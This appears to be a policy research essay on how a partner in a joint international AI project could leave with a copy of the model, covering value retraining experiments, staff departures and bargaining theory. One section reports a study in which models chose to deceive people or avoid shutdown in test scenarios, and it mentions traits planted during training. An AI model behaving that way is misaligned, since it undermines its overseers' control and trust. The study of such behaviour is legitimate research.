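For Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance tried to change a model's values by training it on culturally grounded text. In September 2026 it reported that the training had changed the model's answers to values surveys but had not significantly changed its behavior in open-ended use. The Alliance listed this result under "What didn't work" and planned to work on the gap that autumn.

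*Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), a contributor's record from June, describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same experiment. To bring the model closer to Egyptian values, the contributor took versions of Qwen with 4 billion weights and continued their pretraining on Arabic Wikipedia articles about law, religion, family and ethics. For comparison, other copies were trained on a similar amount of Arabic text about subjects such as weather, sports and mathematics. The contributor then gave each copy a survey in Arabic and asked it to describe in its own words what it would do in various situations.

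The base model's survey answers moved 0.051 further toward Egypt after training on the articles on values than after training on the neutral ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about three times the typical variation between samples of articles. But compared with the base model's answers before this training, they moved only 0.039, just short of the 0.05 that jneums had set in advance as a pass. With the finished model, the articles on values lost their advantage when jneums varied the sample. An earlier result, at seven times the expected noise, also disappeared with a fresh set of articles. In several early runs, just telling the model to answer as an Egyptian worked better than the training.

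Two limitations make the lack of change in behavior less conclusive. The training set never had more than about 800,000 tokens, and a government could collect thousands of times as much. The scoring of open-ended answers was also crude, because a program only measured how close each answer was in meaning to a few standard ones. In one June run, the base model's open-ended answers did move toward Egypt. So the result is mostly a reason for partners not to rely on a survey to check whether retraining has worked, since survey answers seem to be the easiest part to change.

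### How much pretraining settles

A copied model's values may be hard to change by retraining because the model learned some of them before post-training began. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. The researchers then gave the models situations in which an AI system could gain something by behaving badly, such as by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training text reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%.

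All the models then went through the same post-training, which made them more alike, but differences remained. Without special instructions, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaving AI chose badly 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the one trained on ordinary text and 35% for the one trained on good examples. After a little more training on harmless material, the models drifted back toward what they had learned before post-training.

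A partner that leaves with only the finished model can train new behavior into it, but older behavior learned from the joint project's data may reappear, perhaps after a routine update unrelated to values. The copy may also have unwanted traits that someone planted during joint training.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, found another reason pretraining matters. They used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from public data sets for cultural content, such as festivals, customs or political attitudes. About 65% of the pretraining documents had such content, compared with 12% of the samples for instruction training and less than 1% of those for reasoning. The pretraining share is probably lower in a real training run, because the researchers gave small languages almost as much weight as large ones. Human labelers also often disagreed about what counts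 as cultural. But the decline is so steep that these problems can hardly explain it. After pretraining, developers now put much of their effort into mathematics and programming, and little of that material concerns how people live.

A leaver doesn't have to use such data, though. The same researchers found cultural content in 68% of the Aya data set, which volunteers wrote in dozens of languages for instruction training. A government could commission a similar data set, and would have an easier time than a foreign company finding people who know its customs.

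The leaver also wouldn't have to repeat all of pretraining. In the alignment study, the good examples made up only about 1% of the text in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. For a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, a stage of that length would take 1.65 × 10^22 operations and cost about $23,000 at the price used above. The experiment may not carry over to a frontier model, and it concerned how an AI system should behave rather than what Egyptians or Indians value. If it does carry over, a lack of computing power won't stop the leaver from changing the model's values.

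For more control over the model's values, a country leaving the project would need the base model, preferably a copy from before the last stage of pretraining, and would have to redo the expensive post-training. If it has only the finished model, it has less control, and retraining may weaken safeguards it wanted to keep. A country that cares mostly about a few refusals, such as one that wants help choosing targets, might accept this, but one that wants an AI tutor to bring up children in its own traditions probably shouldn't.

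### Which disputes a national derivative can settle

If the project allows national derivatives, the outvoted country could do all of this retraining without leaving, but it would have to repeat at least some of the work for each new shared model. The tasks of one AI Alliance working group include making partners' changes portable.

Adapting a copied model might take only a few weeks of work and a rented cluster. Aircraft partners have spent much more to make their own versions of a shared design. Britain's interceptor version of the Tornado needed a longer fuselage and a new radar, and the radar was so late that the first aircraft flew with ballast in the nose.

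| Dispute | Would a derivative settle it? |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | Yes |
| Answers about borders, history or religion | Mostly, if each country tests the version its public will use |
| What the model refuses to do for a country's own users | Yes, if the project sets no common minimum |
| What the pretraining data include | Only partly, because every derivative starts from the same base |
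| What another partner does with its version | No |
| How fast to develop more capable models | No |
| Who pays, hosts the chips and leads the work | No |

Disputes over what the model should answer are the easiest to settle. Japan and South Korea could each have a version that uses their preferred name for the sea between them, without having to agree on one. Ko's results suggest that they should also test these versions in each other's languages, since a model's position can change with the language or even the script.

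The dispute over targeting is harder to resolve because the solution depends on why the majority objected. Governments that only want to keep such a model away from their own armed forces would be satisfied with a derivative that refuses to help with targeting. Those that object on principle, or fear that one partner's war will involve the rest, would want all derivatives to meet a common minimum standard. Tapestry may face this problem too. It lets partners do their own safety training, but the AI Alliance also has a group working on "safety-preservation constraints" and another that decides what evidence a partner must produce before it can claim that a model is safe. If those constraints ruled out targeting, the outvoted country would again have to choose between giving in and leaving.

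Partners also have to agree on what goes into the pretraining data. Suppose the majority removes detailed texts on weapons or dangerous viruses. A country that wants that knowledge in its own derivative can't restore it by changing what the model refuses, because the model never learned it. The country would have to collect the missing texts and continue the pretraining itself, and the other partners might consider that a breach of the agreement.

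Derivative versions don't resolve disputes over money and control. Building two versions of the Franco-German fighter might have settled whether it should operate from aircraft carriers, but Dassault and Airbus would still have disagreed about who was in charge.

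## How much capability leaves with the staff

A partner that leaves over money or leadership will want to build the next model its own way and will need people who know how. Some of their skill is tacit knowledge, meaning that nobody has written it down and they may struggle to put it into words. "We can know more than we can tell," the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from Canada. He found no laboratory that had built a working one from published papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

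Training a large model takes similar skill. In 2022 Meta published its engineers' log of a training run for a model with 175 billion weights. The engineers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier copy of the weights and changed the settings. A newcomer can read the log, but still has to recognise the next fault, which will look different.

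Tacit knowledge probably matters less in AI than in making turbine blades, because training code does the same thing on anyone's chips, while a furnace recipe may fail in a different factory. Anthropic's deletions from METR's report also suggest that a rival could learn a lot from written information. The knowledge missing from the code is mostly judgment about which experiments are worth the computing power, and memory of failures that nobody wrote up.

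### How far departing teams got

Anthropic began with people who left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine other OpenAI employees who joined them. The weights of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, stayed at OpenAI. But the team had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model gains from more data and computing power, as Anthropic (2021) noted when it announced its first funding.

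About a year later Anthropic had around 40 staff and raised another $580 million. It had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, about 18 months after its founding, and released a version in March 2023. A year after that, Claude 3 Opus beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. By then Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion more. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) called the company a "$965 billion AI juggernaut".

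So a dozen or so people knew enough to start again without the weights, but they needed three years and a lot of money to catch up with their old employer. They were also unusually well suited to the task. They had led much of the work they were leaving and had chosen one another, and the frontier models they had to match were cheap to build by today's standards.

Thinking Machines Lab had more money and has done less well so far. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with about 30 people, many of them from OpenAI, and raised $2 billion that year. Its first model trained from scratch, released on 15 July 2026, has 975 billion weights that anyone can download (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the lab admitted that the model wasn't the best available and intended it for companies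 to fine-tune.

Investors still like Thinking Machines Lab, which was trying to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation in November 2026, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. But it isn't at the frontier and has had trouble keeping its team. Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way*, an automated count of press reports, counts six departures within a year of the company's founding, including two co-founders who went back to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research depends on trust and on what a team has learned together, and that both suffer when people keep changing jobs.

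### A price for the people and the model

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of Inflection, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi. It also hired most of the company's 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. Of this, $620 million was for a license to the models and around $30 million was for dropping any legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

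That comes to about $9 million per employee, before salaries. The price of the people and the price of the model are hard to separate. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, examined the deal in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft told the CMA that the license was meant to let the new staff use what they knew without being sued. The CMA thought intellectual property in this field would probably lose its value unless an expert team kept developing the products. It concluded that a team with the right know-how could count as a business under merger law, even without other assets. Much of the $620 million was therefore presumably payment for the staff.

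The price may also have been low. Investors had put $1.3 billion into Inflection the year before, at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, and Pi had attracted few users. The partners in a joint project whose model was doing well would want a higher price.

Inflection kept its weights, its code and the right to sell them, but the CMA recorded that Microsoft had to lend back some of Inflection's former employees to help the company's new ones. Five months after the deal, Inflection was limiting free use of Pi to save chips. That November its new chief executive, Sean White, said it had stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Inflection was already struggling before the deal, so the loss of staff can't explain all of this, but a company that keeps its weights and loses its team seems to be in a bad position.

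Microsoft didn't get quick results either. Suleyman's division released its first large language model in August 2025, and it ranked 13th on a popular leaderboard. Microsoft was in less of a hurry than most because it could use OpenAI's models. Still, all three teams took about a year and a half to produce a first large model, though their budgets were very different and Microsoft had a license to the old models. A state that left with the weights could use its copy while it built a new model.

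### Semi-secret methods and a $65 billion staff bill

Leicht wants most of his project's engineers to come from the leading American developers, and calls such hiring "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Researchers who change employers bring unpublished methods with them, so secrets don't last long and a newcomer doesn't have to discover everything for itself.

He warns that this channel may close. Developers increasingly divide knowledge among teams, so each researcher knows less of the whole, and AI agents do work that colleagues once had to discuss. The channel was still open in 2026, when researchers kept moving between the leading companies. But a joint project that feared departures could divide its knowledge the same way, and a researcher who went home would then bring back only a small part of the method.

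His staff bill of about $65 billion has four main parts:

| Group | Four-year cost |
|---|---|
| About 7 founders | $2.5 billion |
| About 150 senior researchers | $10 billion |
| About 3,000 technical staff | $40 billion |
| Replacing shares that recruits give up by leaving their companies | at least $10 billion |

Leicht's figures are rough. He would pay senior researchers $5–8 million a year, so 150 of them would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, less than half of what he budgets. The 3,000 technical staff would each get over $3 million a year, partly because his project can't offer them shares in a company that might go public.

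A partner that left a joint project would need far less, since some of its citizens would already work there. If it brought home a ninth of the 3,000 staff, they would cost about $1.1 billion a year at Leicht's rates. A government that can afford the chips can also pay these salaries, although it may struggle to justify paying an engineer $3 million to its teachers and nurses.

### When agents do the research

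Much of this reasoning assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026. According to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from practically none in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

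Writing code is different from knowing what to build, however. Each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Yet AP (2026) reported an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The periods differ, but the gap is so large that something other than code must be limiting progress, probably computing power and the choice of experiments.

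Agents are also getting better at choosing experiments. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If this continues, some of the judgment that used to leave with researchers will be in the model's weights.

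A partner that left with the weights would then need fewer people, mostly to direct and check its copies of the model. Without the weights, it would lose its colleagues from the other partners and the copies of the model that did most of its work. It couldn't count on renting a replacement, because Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, as Leicht notes.

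A partner that left with only the weights would have very capable agents that didn't know the project's history, because agents learn what others have tried by reading the code and the records of past experiments. But agents do their work in text, so a project that relied on thousands of them would accumulate a much fuller record than people usually keep, including many of the dead ends. Some of what used to be tacit would then be in files, which a partner could copy along with the weights. That would make an AI project easier to fork than the experience of Anthropic's founders suggests.

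Staff still matter for now. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, and a person has to notice when 30,000 agents are heading in the wrong direction.

### What a government can recall

Companies recruit people mostly by paying them. Governments can also appeal to loyalty, and Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized countries could "call home" many leading researchers. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. This is an upper limit on how many could be recruited this way, since it includes people who left home decades ago and now have families in the United States.

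Whether a government can order its people back depends on who employs them. Civil servants lent to the project on secondment are still employed by their own ministry, and usually have to return when the ministry ends the arrangement. If the project employs its staff directly, as the European Space Agency mostly does, a government can only ask them to return. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a way that a defector can't reverse. Direct employment would be an obvious way to do this for talent, though staff could still resign.

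Security clearances also give the remaining partners some power. These partners can cut off a departing country's staff from the files on the day it announces its exit, and secrecy laws may still bind those people after they get home. The home government can clear them for its own project, but it can't release them from promises they made under another country's law.

California refuses to enforce almost all non-compete agreements, which forbid people to work for a rival for some time after they leave, and this helped Anthropic's founders. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable. A joint project could require anyone who resigned to take a year of paid leave, and training methods improve so fast that much of their knowledge would be out of date by the end. But an outvoted government might tell its courts or parliament not to recognise such agreements.

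Trade-secret law mostly punishes taking files and is less effective at stopping people from using what they remember. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and Uber soon bought his new company. Uber settled with Google's sister company Waymo in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. A court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, though a presidential pardon spared him. EU law explicitly lets employees keep using experience and skills they acquired honestly.

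Such lawsuits threaten states less than companies because states are often immune in foreign courts. A state's staff are more exposed, since American law allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. An engineer who brought home the training records might therefore risk arrest by travelling to the United States.

### Would the team be complete?

Britain once had to continue a joint project with only part of the team, and what its people had worked on mattered at least as much as how many of them came home. About two dozen British scientists had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos before an American law ended the collaboration in August 1946. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. The returning scientists knew a lot about the bomb's design, but the Americans had kept the British out of plutonium production, so Britain had to work that out for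 itself.

A rough calculation shows the problem for an AI project. Suppose that building a frontier model takes 30 specialised skills, *n* people in the project have each skill, and a share *p* of the staff goes home with the leaver. If the leaver's citizens are spread randomly across the work, the expected number of skills that nobody brings home is

30 × (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of staff that goes home | 5 people per skill | 10 people per skill | 20 people per skill |
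|---|---|---|---|
| 1/18 | 23 missing | 17 missing | 10 missing |
| 1/9 | 17 missing | 9 missing | 3 missing |
| 1/3 | 4 missing | 0 or 1 missing | 0 missing |

The number of skills is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. If one of nine equal partners left, it would be short of many skills even if all its citizens came home. If half of them chose to stay, as some of Inflection's staff did, it would be short of most skills unless the project had plenty of people with each one. The remaining partners would lose few skills, because the departing ninth of the staff would rarely include everyone who had a particular skill.

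A work-share would make it harder for a partner to leave. If one country's engineers handled all the data and another's handled all the reinforcement learning, each country would know only part of the process, as MTU knows only half of an engine. Mixed teams would give every partner some knowledge of each part, which would make leaving easier.

A recalled team of a few dozen competent people could keep a copied model running and fine-tune it, which may be all that the country that wanted help with targeting needs. To train a competitive successor, a small partner would have to fill the gaps in its team by hiring foreigners, relying on agents or learning from its own mistakes. The experience of the companies, which could hire from anywhere, suggests that this would take at least a year and a half. A partner with a third or more of the staff would probably have a nearly complete team from the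 start, if its people had worked on every stage and were willing to return.

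## How the price of exit changes the choice to stay, concede or leave

A partner that could manage alone may have more influence while it stays, because the others know it could leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how leaving a company or organization (exit) and complaining to try to change it (voice) affect each other. When leaving is easy, fewer people complain, and those who care most about quality often leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to trucks. But managers also take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might leave.

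Loyalty delays exit and gives complaints time to work. In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman said he had treated exit as generally without burden unless a member was loyal, and voice as requiring time, effort and sometimes money. That fits a shopper changing brands, and perhaps a state copying a model, but not a partner leaving a joint fighter project.

The book also points out that some exits are incomplete. Parents who take their child out of a bad public school still live among the people it educates. Likewise, a state that forks a model is still affected by what its former partners build, just as they are affected by the fork.

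### When a threat to leave is credible

In bargaining theory, an outside option is the best a party can get by abandoning the talks. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why a better outside option often doesn't bring a better deal.

Suppose two equally patient people take turns proposing how to divide 10. If they can exchange offers quickly, each gets about 5. If one of them could get 3 elsewhere, nothing changes, because she prefers 5 to 3 and the other person knows it. If she could get 6 elsewhere, her threat to leave is credible, so she gets 6 and the other person gets 4. An older method gives each side its outside option first and then splits the rest equally, so an outside option of 3 would give her 6.5. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in a laboratory, and the one based on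 credible threats fit the results well.

However, the prediction depends on the bargaining rules, because it assumes that a party hears a last offer before walking out. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can choose between two buyers. They find that many prices are possible even when everyone is very patient, and that some are reached after costly delay.

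### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. One partner in a joint project has lost a vote, and the other partners act together. Staying is worth 10 to the outvoted partner, minus the cost of the dispute, *d*. Leaving with a copy is worth 7, minus the exit cost, *k*, and harms the others by 6. The partner leaves if

7 − *k* > 10 − *d*, or *d* > 3 + *k*.

Suppose *k* is 8 for a joint aircraft, because a partner that leaves needs factories, suppliers and engines. The partner then leaves with a copy only if *d* exceeds 11, at which point staying is worse than having no project at all. A partner that unhappy might buy foreign jets instead, but the example doesn't include that option. If *k* is 0.5 for a jointly trained model, the partner leaves with a copy if *d* exceeds 3.5.

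Leaving with the model raises the partners' combined total only if 7 − 0.5 − 6 is more than 10 − *d*, so *d* must exceed 9.5. If *d* is between 3.5 and 9.5, the partner gains by leaving, but the others lose more than it gains. If *d* is 5, for example, the leaver gains 1.5 and the others lose 6.

Expensive exit causes a different kind of waste. Partners in a joint aircraft may let a dispute continue that costs one of them 9, even if they could settle it for much less, because they know that partner won't leave.

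### When the others concede

Suppose the others would lose 2 by meeting the complaint, and doing so would end the dispute. If they believe the partner will otherwise leave, they concede, since losing 2 is better than losing 6. The table shows what the partner gets in each case, minus any loss to the others.

| Cost of the dispute | Expensive exit | Cheap exit, others refuse | Cheap exit, others concede if the threat is credible |
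|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stays: 7 | Stays: 7 | Stays without a concession: 7 |
| 5 | Stays: 5 | Leaves: 0.5 | Stays: 8 |
| 10 | Stays: 0 | Leaves: 0.5 | Stays: 8 |

When a dispute causes a loss of 5, easy exit can lead to either the best outcome or the worst, depending on whether the others concede. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's idea into a similar game. An organization's leaders can prevent a damaging exit by changing policy, and members who bear the burden of having a voice get a share of the gain from avoiding that exit.

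The threatened exit also has to harm the other members more than a concession would. If New Zealand's departure would harm them by only 1, they would let it leave rather than make a concession that harms them by 2. Members with many chips and researchers would therefore have the most leverage in a joint AI project. But a small member could still do a lot of damage by passing the weights to someone else.

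Forethought describes threats of this kind in explaining how other democracies might persuade the United States to accept a joint project. They could start an "Airbus for AGI", or threaten to cut corners and race or to sell model weights to China. Forethought says such threats "might not even need to be particularly credible", because the United States would be giving up fairly little. The smaller the concession, the less likely exit has to be to justify making it. If the others think the partner will leave with probability *q*, their expected loss from refusing is 6*q*. They should make a concession that means giving up 2 if *q* is above one in three, and one that means giving up 0.5 if *q* is above one in twelve.

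### Disputes that a threat won't settle

Some disputes leave little room for compromise. A model either helps armed forces choose targets or refuses. If the majority objects to such help on principle, its loss from giving in might be 8 instead of 2, and it would rather let the partner leave. The majority could offer something else, such as money or a larger work-share. With a *d* of 5, the partner would stay for anything it valued at more than 1.5. But a government that has told its voters it needs the targeting model may find it hard to accept a data center instead.

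In theory, even small indivisibilities can make the outcome of bargaining unpredictable. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if two very patient people can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium. There are far fewer possible compromises on a shared alignment target than there are cents in a dollar. National derivatives of the model would avoid this problem in some disputes.

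The others also can't see how much the dispute harms the partner, so a partner with a minor complaint might pretend it is about to leave. If more than a third of such threats are real, the majority does better by conceding to all of them than by refusing all of them, but conceding encourages more bluffing. Eventually the majority will probably refuse a threat it believes is a bluff, and the partner may have meant it.

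Caro Burnett and Carrasco's *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power* studies two parties that repeatedly make a joint decision. Each party privately knows what it prefers, neither can pay the other, and either can leave. The paper proves that no decision rule can be fully efficient, however patient the parties are. Partners voting on one model after another would be in a similar position, except that governments can usually pay each other.

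A partner can also repeat its threat to fork. If the others lose 2 with each concession, they lose 8 after four, which is more than the 6 they would lose from a fork. A majority that expects a new demand with every model should therefore refuse the first demand, even though meeting it would be worthwhile if it were the only one.

The majority can also demand too much. *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, a draft paper by Gieczewski (2023), models one party that makes an offer in every period and a second that accepts or quits. Accepting a poor offer suggests that the second party would accept a worse one. If small, temporary changes also affect its willingness to accept, and the first party can't observe them perfectly, the offers may get worse until the second party quits. An outvoted state that stays quiet to be a good partner might therefore make another bad vote more likely.

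### A threat that ages

The threat to leave weakens as the partner's copy of the model ages, and recovers when the next shared model is finished. If the copy is worth 4 instead of 7, leaving is worth only 3.5, and the partner leaves only if *d* exceeds 6.5. A partner that loses 5 from a dispute can credibly threaten to leave just after a training run, but not once the copy has lost much of its value. It therefore has a reason to raise its complaint soon after a new model is finished, while the majority has a reason to postpone the discussion.

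These periods of leverage could be short, since a free model overtook Fable 5 in less than five months. But a state that only wants to recognise vehicles in photographs may still value its copy at 7 a year later. Its threat to leave would last much longer, and the majority couldn't safely judge that threat by how far the copy had fallen behind the frontier.

### Whether to join in the first place

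A state deciding whether to join doesn't know which votes it will lose. Suppose *d* will be either 0 or 10, with equal odds, and nobody concedes. With expensive exit, the state stays either way and gets 10 if *d* is 0 and 0 if *d* is 10, so joining is worth 5 on average. With cheap exit, it still gets 10 if *d* is 0, but if *d* is 10 it leaves and gets 6.5, for an average of 8.25.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects states to prefer agreements with a plausible way out because their views on the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly. Finke is writing about treaties that restrict AI development, but the reasoning also applies to joint projects. States are also more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

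However, the other partners can leave cheaply too. Suppose there are two partners, and the second independently has a 50% chance of forking. Its fork would harm the first partner by 6, whether or not the first partner also leaves. This lowers the average value of joining with cheap exit by 3, to 5.25, which is barely more than the 5 with expensive exit. If the harm were above 6.5, expensive exit would be better.

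Concessions change the result much more than ease of leaving does. If each partner always meets the other's complaint, and each concession lowers its own payoff by 2, each gets 10 but concedes half the time, so joining is worth 9 on average. States deciding whether to join should therefore care at least as much about how the project settles disputes as about how easily they can leave.

Experimental evidence on easy exit is less encouraging. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, paired anonymous subjects who chose in each period whether to work on a joint project or alone. Partners couldn't see each other's effort, and even a hard-working pair could fail through bad luck. Subjects left too often, especially when barriers to exit were low, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave. High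 barriers produced better results overall. The partnerships that survived low barriers were no more cooperative than the others, so they didn't make up for the breakups.

The subjects could only choose a project and how hard to work on it, so the experiment is closest to the version of the example in which nobody concedes. Governments can negotiate, and they have much more to lose. Subjects who left could also return in the next period, whereas former partners in an AI project might find it hard to trust each other again.

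A partner can decide to leave because it fears that the other will leave first. Suppose leaving first let a partner avoid the harm of 6. Even with no dispute, staying would be worth 10 − 6*q*, where *q* is the chance that the other leaves, and leaving would be worth 6.5. The partner would therefore leave if it thought *q* was above about 58%. In reality, leaving first would avoid only some of the harm. A partner could move its staff and chips before the project fell apart, but it couldn't avoid a race between the two resulting developers.

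A notice period might reduce some of this fear. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data center so far took to build. Most of the 86 international agreements compared in earlier research require longer notice. In a joint project, four months would give the remaining partners some time to replace chips and staff, but not enough to train a new team.

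### Holding back money and know-how

A partner that expects others to leave may contribute less while everyone is still in the project. Suppose it has a training method, and sharing it would take 3 units of effort and lost advantage. The partner gains 4 units from sharing if the partnership lasts, but only 1 if another partner forks and takes the method along. It should share only if the chance of a fork is below one in three. Dassault had a similar reason not to teach Airbus too much about fighters. An AI partner could also hold back its best researchers, or invest in data centers at home instead of a joint one abroad.

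Economists call a related difficulty the hold-up problem, in which one party invests and the other can then take much of the benefit without paying for it. *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (Pitchford and Snyder, 2004) describes an extreme case in which the second party can take everything, so the first invests nothing. The paper shows that dividing the investment into instalments can solve most of the problem, because the second party repays each instalment to get the next.

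In their numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1, and the relationship has a 10% chance of breaking down for an outside reason after each instalment. The first instalment is 0.20 and the next is about 0.11. If the relationship ends after the first instalment, the parties get 70% of the possible benefit. If it lasts for five instalments, they get at least 91%.

But each instalment has to be small compared with what is still to come, so in this model the instalments shrink over time. There also can't be a known last instalment, because the second party would have no reason to repay it and so the first party wouldn't invest it. The one before would then be the last, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier instalment in turn.

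The model in Compte and Jehiel's *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (2004) is closer to a fork. Parties can stop contributing at any time and use everything contributed so far for a smaller project. This option alone is enough to make them contribute gradually.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that states in a "CERN for AI" could raise their investments step by step, each in response to the others. A state worried about safety or security could hold back its next contribution. The more each state invested, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size at home. The paper says this could eventually make an AI arms race less likely, if states had enough reason to start investing.

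In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used a laboratory game where a group succeeded only if everyone contributed, and tested raising the required contribution gradually. When the stakes were high, groups did best if the requirement had risen slowly, rather than starting high or jumping suddenly.

Pitchford and Snyder's main requirement is that a partner loses more by missing future instalments than it gains by leaving with the current one. Their instalments shrink over time, while AI training runs have been getting more expensive, but a growing project can still meet the requirement as long as the partners expect each model to be followed by a much better one. The requirement isn't met if they expect the next model to be the last, perhaps because it will be AGI or because a four-year budget like Leicht's is about to run out.

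Instalments are also a poor fit for a single training run, because half a run may produce a model that nobody wants. One remedy is to collect pledges first. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991), partners take turns contributing money they can't get back, and may fail to finish a project that would benefit them all. If they pay only after pledges cover the full cost, the outcome is efficient. Pledges would help fund a run, but wouldn't stop a partner from leaving with the finished model.

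### The harm to those who stay

The conclusions depend heavily on setting the harm a fork does to the other partner at 6. Whatever *k* is, the gap between the point at which a partner wants to leave and the point at which leaving raises the total equals this harm. If the harm were only 1, joining with a low exit cost would be worth 7.75 instead of 5.25, even if nobody ever conceded. The conclusions also depend heavily on the difference between staying, worth 10, and having a copy, worth 7. With an exit cost of only 0.5, partners stay in an AI partnership mainly because they expect to benefit from future shared models.

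When a partner leaves an aircraft program, those who stay mostly lose money and time. Replacing Turkey's suppliers was slow and expensive, but it didn't make the F-35 more dangerous to its owners. In an AI project, a departing member would also take its chips and staff. Losing the chips might delay the others by only a few weeks, and the larger worry is that the departing member would become their rival.

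A rival would undermine the project's ability to pause, which MacAskill values, because the rival could use the time to catch up. The leaver may also have weaker safeguards, either because it disagreed with the original ones or because it can't afford to test its models as carefully. If its data centers are less secure, a thief could steal a model there that the others had protected well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two AI developers would restrain themselves. Each chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety work advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety work, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both keep to the speed of safety work. Both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5%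 a year.

The developers may still race. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. In a middle range, both racing and restraint are possible, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium but steady racing no longer is. A fork is therefore probably most worrying when the danger is serious but not so obvious that both sides would slow down on their own.

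Restraint is also harder if developers can hide their progress for a while, since one can build a larger lead before the other responds. Former partners would know each other's starting point exactly, but this knowledge would soon be out of date. The model also assumes that both developers agree on the size of the risk, which partners that split over safety would not.

In this model, the risk depends only on the more advanced AI, so a fork that stays behind and keeps its safeguards adds no risk by itself. But it may make the leader less willing to pause.

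The leaver would also suffer from a disaster, which should discourage some forks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain how an agreement between two rival blocs could be stable. The first bloc to defect gains an advantage but restarts a race that could end in catastrophe for both. If the leaver in the worked example expected to lose 2 from the race, it would leave only if *d* exceeded 5.5, instead of 3.5.

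The partners could also make a leaver compensate the others for the harm it causes them. If it had to give them 6, for example by forfeiting its share, it would leave only if *d* exceeded 9.5, which is exactly when leaving raises the total. But the others would then lose nothing if it left, so they would have no reason to concede and lose 2. Even a partner losing 10 from a dispute would have to leave or put up with it, although settling the dispute would give a much higher total.

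## What easy exit did to shared models, open-source software and treaties

In the worked example, easy exit gave the best result when the others conceded and the worst when they refused. The example's numbers are invented, so they can't show which happens more often. Companies that share models, programmers who share code and states that sign treaties can all leave more easily than a partner in a joint fighter project, and enough of them have tried leaving that there is a record of the results.

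### Runway publishes Stable Diffusion 1.5

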